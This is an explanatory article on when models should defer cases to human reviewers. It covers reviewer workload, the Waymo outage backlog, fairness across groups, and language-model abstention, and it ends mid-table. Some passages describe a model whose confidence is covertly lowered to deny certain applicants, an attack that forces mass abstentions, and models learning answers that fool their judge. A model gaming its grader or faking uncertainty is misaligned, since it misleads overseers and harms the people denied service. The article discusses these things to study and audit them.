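On average, the radiologists and fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, contrary to the objection to deferral that reviewers will simply approve whatever the model suggests. But the Serengeti participants followed the model most when they were unsure, and a system that defers difficult cases will send its reviewers many they are unsure about.

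AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. Without access to AI advice, they declined 17% of the time in one comparison. With access, they almost never declined, and their average confidence nearly doubled. A deferral system needs reviewers who will ask for a second opinion or another test when neither they nor the model can give a reliable answer.

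Another objection is that attention fades when few cases need a decision. The fact-checkers' reduced effort and the German radiologists' lower rate of finding cancers in mammograms tagged "normal" are some evidence of a related problem. But both findings concern cases on which the model is confident, whereas a reviewer of deferred cases might wait hours for one to arrive. The Serengeti test can't show how people would perform on such a shift, because it gave them a steady supply of photographs for only 20 to 30 minutes.

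Short experiments can't measure whether reviewers lose skill over time. Reviewers who see only deferred cases may forget what ordinary ones look like, and trainees may never learn. An organisation could check for this by having its reviewers judge a sample of cases without the model every few months. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, it would need about 680 cases in each period, so it may have to pool results from a whole team.

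### What to show reviewers

On this evidence, a sensible default is to tell reviewers that the model deferred a case but withhold its prediction until they have recorded their own decision. The recorded decisions can also be used to measure how accurate reviewers are without help, which is needed for the deferral rule. Whether to reveal the prediction afterwards depends on how often the model is right about deferred cases and how reviewers respond to it. The system could list the plausible options when a case is ambiguous, as most of the surveyed clinicians wanted. There is less reason to show a prediction when the case is unfamiliar. Reviewers should also be able to answer "I don't know" and pass the case on.

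Mixing routine cases into the queue might help reviewers keep their skills and stay alert, but the experiments described here didn't test this. Adding one routine case for every nine deferred ones would increase the number of reviews by 11%. Reviewers would also need labels to tell which cases the model deferred. Knowing this added 3.5 points in the Serengeti experiment, but labels may lead reviewers to pay less attention to the routine cases.

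Routine cases with known answers can reveal a careless reviewer, but they are a poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases. To measure that accuracy, the organisation needs deferred cases whose true answers emerge later. It could randomly vary the message reviewers see with these cases and compare their accuracy. Detecting a difference between 58.4% and 61.9% would take about 3,000 cases for each message, so a small clinic would have to pool data with others.

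## Reviewers' time, fallbacks and unequal burdens

Reviewers who judge deferred cases well can still handle only a limited number of them. The sixth premise of the argument for deferral is that someone is available to review each declined case, and that the burden on staff and on the people who wait is acceptable.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a bank's model handles 10,000 payments a day and declines to predict on 4% of them. Reviewers get those 400 payments and have time for 500. Then conditions change, many trust scores fall, and the model declines to predict on 20%, or 2,000 payments a day.

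If the bank keeps its threshold fixed, the queue grows by 1,500 payments a day. After three days, 4,500 payments are waiting. Even if conditions then return to normal, reviewers can clear only 100 more payments a day than arrive, so the queue takes another 45 days to disappear.

The bank can instead fix the number of reviews. It sends the 500 lowest-scoring payments to reviewers each day and lets the model decide the other 1,500. Nobody waits, but if the model errs on 20% of those 1,500 and reviewers would err on 8%, the bank makes 180 more errors a day than if reviewers decided them all.

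The better choice depends on what a delay costs. If an error costs $100 and a review $5, reviewing one of the 1,500 payments saves 0.12 × 100 − 5, or $7 on average. But each extra review also delays the payments behind it. Until the queue clears, the waiting times total about 108,000 days, or 24 days for each of the 4,500 extra reviews. The fixed threshold is therefore cheaper only if delaying a payment by one day costs less than $7 / 24, or about 29 cents.

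Under a quota, reviewers' workload rises only from 400 to 500, so staff may not notice that 2,000 payments fell below the old threshold. The bank should keep counting those payments, because a sudden jump is a warning that the model is receiving cases it wasn't trained for. A policy that sends more unfamiliar cases to people, like the fraud detection policy described earlier, will fill the queue fastest when such cases become more common.

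Reviewers need spare time on ordinary days too, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times,

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps cases waiting for four times the length of a review. At 95%, the wait is 19 times the length of a review.

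### Assigning cases to a team with limited time

When the number of reviews is limited, they help most on payments where the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by the widest margin. These aren't always the lowest-scoring payments, and the margin differs from one reviewer to another. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system called DeCCaF to take this into account.

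DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. An assigner then gives each case in a batch, such as one day's alerts, to the classifier or to one analyst. It maximizes the expected number of correct decisions while keeping every analyst within a workload limit.

Considering the whole batch at once matters, as this invented example with two payments shows. Each analyst has time for only one.

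| Chance of being right | Payment 1 | Payment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

A system that assigns the payments in order gives the first to analyst A, the better of the two, and has to give the second to analyst B. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.55. Swapping the assignments raises it to 1.80.

Earlier methods for several experts generally assumed that every expert had judged every training case. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a bank's ordinary records contain. It trains a single model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn patterns that analysts share even when each has a short record. Engineers set workload limits when they assign cases, so they don't have to retrain anything when an analyst is on leave. They also give costlier mistakes more weight in training.

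Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a million artificial applications to open a bank account, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. A classifier and nine simulated analysts each handled about a tenth of the alerts raised by a screening model. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The "One by one" column shows an earlier method that gives each alert to the analyst or classifier it rates most likely to be right among those with capacity left.

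| False alarms from screening | Cost of rejecting a genuine applicant | Classifier alone | Random | One by one | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

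Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, which by these figures seems to be relative to the one-by-one method. In the first row, DeCCaF was no better than random assignment. Its estimates of who would be right were also poor, with an AUROC below 0.5, when rejecting a genuine applicant cost only 0.011. DeCCaF still saved money in the fourth row, perhaps because the classifier's probabilities were reliable enough to show which alerts it should handle.

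Real analysts may be harder to predict than the simulated ones in the test. The researchers also fixed each share at about a tenth, so the results show how to divide a given amount of work but not how many cases to defer.

If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate rises, and a manager may mistake this for poor work. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining.

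### The San Francisco power cut

A bank can collect a day's alerts before assigning them, but a driverless car at an intersection needs an answer within seconds. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed.

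According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks had to collect cars 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

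The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its path. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and others blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, so help had run short for the people dealing with stopped cars as well as for the cars.

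SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

KQED reported that by March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That may be plenty on a normal day. If each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests keep 25 operators busy. But if 800 of the cars start sending ten requests an hour, as could happen in a power cut, the fleet needs 85 operators. A small team can serve a large fleet only as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

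Stalled cars can also block one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. A disaster can cut the cars' connection to the staff altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that this outage also disrupted mobile phone networks.

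Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, Fortune (2025) reported. The distinction is less sharp than that, because the software determined how often the cars requested confirmation. Waymo acknowledges that it set cautious confirmation rules early on and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. Since nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, many of the requests may have been unnecessary. To find out, the company would have to count how often remote staff changed what a car was about to do.

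Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as without power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that, according to Waymo, cars with this information no longer need to ask at each dark signal. At a city hearing in March, the company said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

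California now also requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and lets local officials order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026.

These measures don't prevent every kind of mass stoppage, because marking a region as without power helps with dark signals but not with floods. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in November 2026 because they couldn't get through flooded streets in a storm, and that the company paused its San Francisco service again.

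### Choosing a fallback

When no reviewer is free, or a review would take too long, a system needs another way to handle a declined case. It can pass the case to a second model, order a further test, ask someone for a missing fact, wait, or take a default action.

A second model takes little time and no staff, but its average accuracy, like a reviewer's, is a poor guide to its accuracy on declined cases. If both models were trained on the same data, they may misclassify the same unusual payment, and the second may do so with high confidence. The second model therefore needs its own threshold and its own test on cases that the first one declined. The next section describes systems that pass difficult questions from a small language model to a larger one.

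A further test provides new information. Suppose a payment has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, and a test flags 90% of frauds and 10% of genuine payments. If the test flags the payment, the chance of fraud rises to 69%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 2.7%. In the earlier example, where a missed fraud costs $200, a false alarm costs $50 and the reviewer is fallible, the bank approves payments whose chance of fraud is below 3.6% and blocks those above 77%. So it can approve the payments that the test doesn't flag, which removes 74% of the reviews, but it still has to review the rest.

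Tests can do harm. A biopsy carries risks for the patient, and a laboratory result may come too late to treat sepsis. A test may also repeat the original mistake. For example, a digit reader that labels a photograph of a squashed insect as a 4 may do the same with a second photograph.

Sometimes a single fact would settle the case. A bank can text its customer to ask whether a payment is theirs, and the system decides once it has the answer. This takes much less of a person's time than a full review. Asking is unsafe if the person doesn't know the answer or has a reason to lie, as when a thief has the customer's phone. When many cases depend on the same fact, someone should supply it once for all of them. With Waymo's new way of marking a region without power, one entry replaces the questions that hundreds of cars would otherwise send.

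Waiting makes sense when time will bring new information and the delay does little harm. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer overnight may hear from the customer by morning. Waiting is dangerous for a patient with sepsis, whose condition can worsen by the hour, and for a car in the path of an ambulance. Unless new information settles some of the cases, waiting also leaves reviewers with the same pile later, along with the next day's cases.

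A safe default is a fixed action for when nothing else works, such as blocking a payment or stopping a car. The safest action depends on the mix of cases the model declines. At the prices above, blocking is cheaper than approving only if more than 20% of the declined payments are fraudulent. If 40% are fraudulent, blocking costs $30 per payment and approving costs $80. If a change in shopping habits fills the queue with genuine payments and the fraudulent share drops to 10%, blocking costs $45 and approving costs $20.

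The safety of a default can also depend on how many cases get it at once. One car that stops and waits at an intersection causes a short delay, but dozens doing so together can block streets that fire crews need. Testing the default on one car at a time won't reveal this problem, so an operator needs to simulate the whole fleet using it at once, with remote staff overloaded and the phone network down.

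Each fallback also needs a time limit. For example, a car that gets no answer within 30 seconds could pull over if it can do so safely. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, but by then the streets were congested.

### How declining can widen gaps between groups

People whose cases get low scores more often also wait for review more often, and the extra waiting may not bring them more accurate decisions. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that when a model declines some cases, its accuracy on the rest often improves least for the groups on which it was already least accurate.

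The reason lies in each group's margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, Jones and colleagues measure confidence as

confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the predicted answer. This is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is 88%. At a threshold τ, the system declines every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ, so

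accuracy on accepted cases = share with margin at least τ / (share with margin at least τ + share with margin at most −τ)

In the following invented example, the margins in three groups are normally distributed with averages of 1, 0.25 and −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The threshold is 1. The last column is based on the assumption that reviewers decide 90% of declined cases correctly in every group.

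| Group | Accuracy without declining | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted cases | Accuracy including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 52% | 96% | 93% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 68% | 83% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 32% | 71% |

Declining to predict widens the gap between groups A and B on accepted cases from 24 to 27 percentage points. It lowers accuracy for group C, because the model is wrong about most people in that group and tends to be more confident when it is wrong. A higher threshold therefore removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a class of symmetric distributions that includes normal distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

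They tested this on five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need diagnosis and treatment.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets when the models declined more cases, but the results varied for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy fell on the task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the lowest group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from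 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them over cases without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst-off group. The results were similar whether the scores came from Monte Carlo dropout or from the models' own probabilities.

These findings cover only the cases that the model keeps. In the invented example, reviews reduce the overall gap between groups A and B from 24 to 10 points, because group B gets more of them. Deferral can therefore make the whole system fairer while making its automatic decisions less fair. But this depends on having enough reviewers who are equally accurate for every group. If declined cases wait without review, group B waits more often and still gets less accurate automatic decisions.

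One remedy is to train the model differently. Jones and colleagues used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the average error of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average over everyone. Accuracy then varied much less between groups, and declining improved the worst-off group's accuracy at about the same rate as in the imaginary system, though small gaps remained on two sets. However, the method needs a group label for every training example. An organisation may not have those labels or may not be allowed to collect them, and it has to know in advance which groups to protect.

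The organisation can also set a separate threshold for each group, but it then has to know the group of each new case as well. A separate threshold may also leave almost none of a group's cases to automate. For group B to reach group A's 96% on accepted cases, its threshold would have to rise from 1 to about 6, and the model would then decline almost everyone in the group. When the scores rank a group's errors this badly, the organisation has to improve the model or have people decide that group's cases.

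### When a low score is a pretext

The low scores discussed so far reflect real uncertainty, but Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confidential Guardian* that an organisation could also deliberately lower its model's scores for people it doesn't want to serve. Suppose a lender wants to avoid certain applicants. Regulators might notice if it rejected them openly. If its model labels them "uncertain" instead, they enter a long review with extra demands for documents, and many give up.

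Checking the model's accuracy won't reveal this, because the model can still correctly predict that these applicants would repay. In five tests, Rabanser and colleagues showed that a model's confidence in its predictions for chosen groups could drop sharply while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The manipulation affects calibration because it leaves the model's confidence in its predictions for these applicants far below its accuracy. The proposed audit has three steps for detecting such mismatches.

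1. The auditor chooses a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. The lender runs its model on them and proves, using cryptography, that the scores really come from that model.
3. The auditor learns whether confidence and accuracy agree closely enough at every level of confidence, but learns nothing else about the model.

The cryptographic method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. With this method, the lender can keep its model secret but cannot make up the scores. In the five tests, the manipulation at least doubled the expected calibration error, and the mismatch was largest at the targeted confidence level. Checking each level separately is important when the affected group is small. If 2% of applicants get scores 30 points too low, that alone adds at most 0.6 points to the overall calibration error.

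Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The audit can miss the manipulation if its cases include too few people from the affected group, so the auditor needs some idea of who might be a target. Models can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty. The proofs also take a lot of computing for large models. They took about 0.4 seconds per case for a small credit-decision network, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases, and 333 seconds per image for a larger network that estimates age from photographs, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

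Outsiders can also abuse a system's ability to decline. Rabanser and colleagues cite Lorenz and colleagues (2023), who showed that an attacker can make a system decline many cases it would normally handle. The extra reviews take staff time away from genuine cases, even if the attack causes no wrong predictions.

A calibration audit covers a model's decision to decline to predict, but not how people are treated afterwards. A lender with well-calibrated trust scores can still put some applicants in a slower queue or ask them for more documents. To detect this, a regulator would need to know, for each group, how many applicants the model declined to make a prediction for, how long they waited, how many gave up and what the reviewers decided.

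## Language models that decline to answer

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. Its confidence is harder to measure than that of a model that scores loan applications, which chooses between a few outcomes and can later be checked against what happened. A language model has no fixed list of classes, it can word the same answer in many ways, and someone has to judge whether the text is right.

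Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The model gives a probability of 40% to "1932", 30% to "In 1932", 20% to "It opened in 1932" and 10% to "1934". The three wordings that give the date as 1932 add up to 90%, but the most probable of them has only 40%. A system that requires a probability of at least 80% for a single wording would decline to give an answer that is probably right.

The judge is usually another language model, which compares the answer with a reference. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are wrong, and the judge mislabels 4% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. The measured error rate is 0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 4.9%, so this judge can't confirm that a 1% limit holds. A model may also learn during training to write wrong answers that its judge marks as right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore used one judge for training and a different one for testing in *Strong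 Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026).

### Four scores for a written answer

The cheapest score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

score = (1/n) × sum over tokens i = 1 to n of ln(probability of token i, given the text before it)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its average log-probability is −0.34, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.71 per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But a low score may still mean only that the model could have worded the answer differently.

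Alternatively, the system can prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. A related method, P(True), gives the model its own answer with a prompt to judge whether it is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score.

Semantic entropy measures agreement among repeated answers. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

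entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln(share))

If six of ten answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1929, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge often gives incompatible answers to the same question, according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Entropy doesn't detect the error when the model has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time.

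Engineers can also train a separate model to predict whether an answer is correct. A common type, the probe, is a small classifier that uses the language model's internal features. It requires access to those features and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, but it adds little computation to each new answer. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one.

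### How well the scores rank errors

Zhang and colleagues compared average log-probability, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions from three standard datasets without looking anything up. Average log-probability was the worst of the four at separating wrong answers from right ones. When the system withheld the same number of answers with each score, 59% of the answers withheld for low log-probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. The probe was the most consistent score, although semantic entropy did better for one model on two of the three datasets.

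The confidence percentages that language models state only weakly distinguish correct answers from errors, even in recent systems. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. The agents audited 750 medical cases, each with a question such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, where 0.5 is random. More accurate agents were no better at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct answers.

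Many agents also used few distinct percentages, and no threshold can separate cases with the same score. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five, and Google's models gave 100% on up to 73% of cases.

Checking whether a model's answers agree gives better results, at least on short factual questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then checked whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system declined to answer. The table shows outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from the scores in the paper.

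| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones. But a quarter of the answers that passed were still wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

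### Choosing from a fixed list

When an organisation can list the possible answers in advance, different wordings of the same answer are no longer a problem. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models built for this. The models take a question, its context and up to 255 options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. For a parcel that arrived damaged, a model might return 64% for a refund, 21% for a replacement, 11% for passing the case on and 4% for asking the customer for more information.

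As part of its training, GLiDE learned to reproduce the final probabilities of a slower model that reasons step by step, including how much uncertainty remained after the reasoning. The next table shows how often the 27-billion-parameter version was wrong at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
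| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

A threshold of 0.9 removes about 92% of the errors, but about 61% of the withheld answers are right. GLiDE's expected calibration error was 2.0% overall, the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models on the same leaderboard. It was 7.5% on knowledge questions, so a company that uses GLiDE for factual questions should set the threshold using factual questions. The probabilities still add up to 100% when the right answer is missing from the list, as a digit reader's do when it is given a picture of an insect.

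### A scoring rule that penalises guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding an instruction to test questions: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right,

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

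Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence q is above the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction.

Ordinary grading corresponds to a t of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model declines to answer those 40, and the other guesses.

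| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 9 | 60 | −260 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. They argue that developers use such results to choose data, training methods and finished models, and so end up with models that guess. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

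Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model produces false answers in the first place. In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate text, and it can only memorise facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but ordinary grading discourages this.

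In the 2026 tests, Kalai and colleagues also added the rule to the SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as t rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question was 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero unless they used the consistency check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule could not have a negative expected score, so the models were overconfident.

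### Replies to the argument about guessing

Training can make a language model more or less likely to output "I don't know", which is a sequence of tokens like any other answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model never chooses between answering and staying silent. It always computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its text but not the need to produce some. This is true of how the model works, but a model can decline to answer while still producing text. A stronger worry is that a model might learn to output "I don't know" in the wrong places, and only tests can show whether it does.

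A second reply, from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that the theory attributes false answers to both inability and incentives but doesn't separate the two experimentally. The study proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest answer looks different in each case.

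*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations besides this one. The first is that human raters, whose preferences guide later training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds to claims that hallucination is inevitable by pointing out that a model can decline when it is uncertain. The proof and this response seem compatible, because a model that declines fails to match the true answer but doesn't state a false one.

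Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Whether users ask about a drug dose or a film, they may expect the model to judge how much an error would matter. The rule also does not account for hedged answers such as "probably 1932".

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A system can withhold a finished answer whose score falls below a threshold, or the model itself can learn to write "I don't know". Allahyar and colleagues show the difference with a model that has "I don't know" among its options. Suppose it gives 40% to one answer, 35% to "I don't know" and 25% to another answer. The model picks the first answer because it has the highest probability, but a 90% threshold would withhold it. An organisation can use both methods.

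TruthRL, a method for training models to decline, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% sure. A hospital that wanted a 90% threshold would have to train another model with a larger penalty for wrong answers.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states. They traced the failure of an earlier attempt to a step in the training method. For each question, the method generates several answers, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table shows how strongly training pushes against each wrong answer when six of eight answers are right and two are wrong.

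| Target | Penalty | After dividing | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1.73 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.73 | −7.5 |

Dividing removes the difference between the targets, so the model has little reason to treat them differently. He and colleagues left out the division. Because very large penalties can make training unstable, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. Multiplying every reward for a given target by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

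The 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a target accuracy of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore responds to the target but falls nine points short at 90%. A bank that needs 90% accuracy would still have to measure the model's accuracy on tuning data and might need a separate threshold.

### Does training improve declining or answering?

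Comparisons between such methods can mislead when the models answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers. These figures don't show which is better at declining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

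They therefore compared TruthRL with an outside threshold at the same coverage. With semantic entropy as the score, the average error rate on accepted answers was 31.3% for the threshold and 26.9% for TruthRL. But TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for the threshold. Its error rate was lower because training had corrected more of the original model's answers than it had made wrong.

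One alternative to TruthRL is to train a model only to answer accurately, then apply a threshold to a score to decide when it should decline. With a probe as the score, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's across three versions of TruthRL, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, the approach was slightly worse on average.

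Training for accuracy sometimes made the model's own confidence scores worse at ranking errors. Retraining the probe afterwards largely avoided this loss, so an organisation should refit its score whenever it updates the model. The threshold also remained adjustable, whereas TruthRL's coverage usually varied by less than 5 points even after retraining with different rewards for declining. An outside threshold is therefore the better default for short factual questions and models of this size. The study didn't test larger models or agents.

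A threshold may not help with questions that have no answer. If a user asks when a town's second bridge opened, but the town has only one, a model may give the same date ten times and get a perfect agreement score. Chatrath and colleagues note that AbstentionBench (2025) tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. In their own medical audits, the correct verdict in 20% of cases was that the record lacked the necessary data or was medically ambiguous. An agent that gives this verdict has answered correctly, so the system should not treat the case as declined.

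### Passing questions to a larger model

In a cascade, a small language model answers the questions on which its score is high and passes the rest to a larger one. Suppose the large model alone would get 90% of 1,000 questions right at a cost of $20, and running the small model on the same questions costs $1. The small model keeps 70% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, and the large model gets 80% of the rest right. The cascade is then right on 90.5% of the questions and costs $7.

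The cost of computing the score can cancel much of this saving. If the small model has to answer each question ten times to calculate semantic entropy, the cascade costs at least $16. A probe or a token probability may therefore be a better choice, even if it is slightly worse at ranking errors.

The smallest models may also have the least reliable scores. In the GLiDE family, the calibration error was 2.1% for the latest version with 27 billion parameters, 1.7% for the one with 9 billion and 6.6% for the one with 2 billion. The 2-billion model took 37 milliseconds per decision, and the 27-billion model took 122. A cascade that starts with the smallest model would need a threshold set on that model's scores.

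### Qualifying agents with human review

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, propose judging a business agent together with the people who review its work. Their method, READY, has three steps.

1. Run the agent on representative cases with known answers.
2. On half the cases, find the cheapest threshold at which the agent and its reviewers together meet a target for correct results.
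3. Fix the threshold and check it on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound is above the target.

The target in the medical audits was 76%. The table gives results for six of the 16 agents, and its last column is the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each agent would still qualify.

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases reviewed | Reviewer accuracy needed |
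|---|---|---|---|---|
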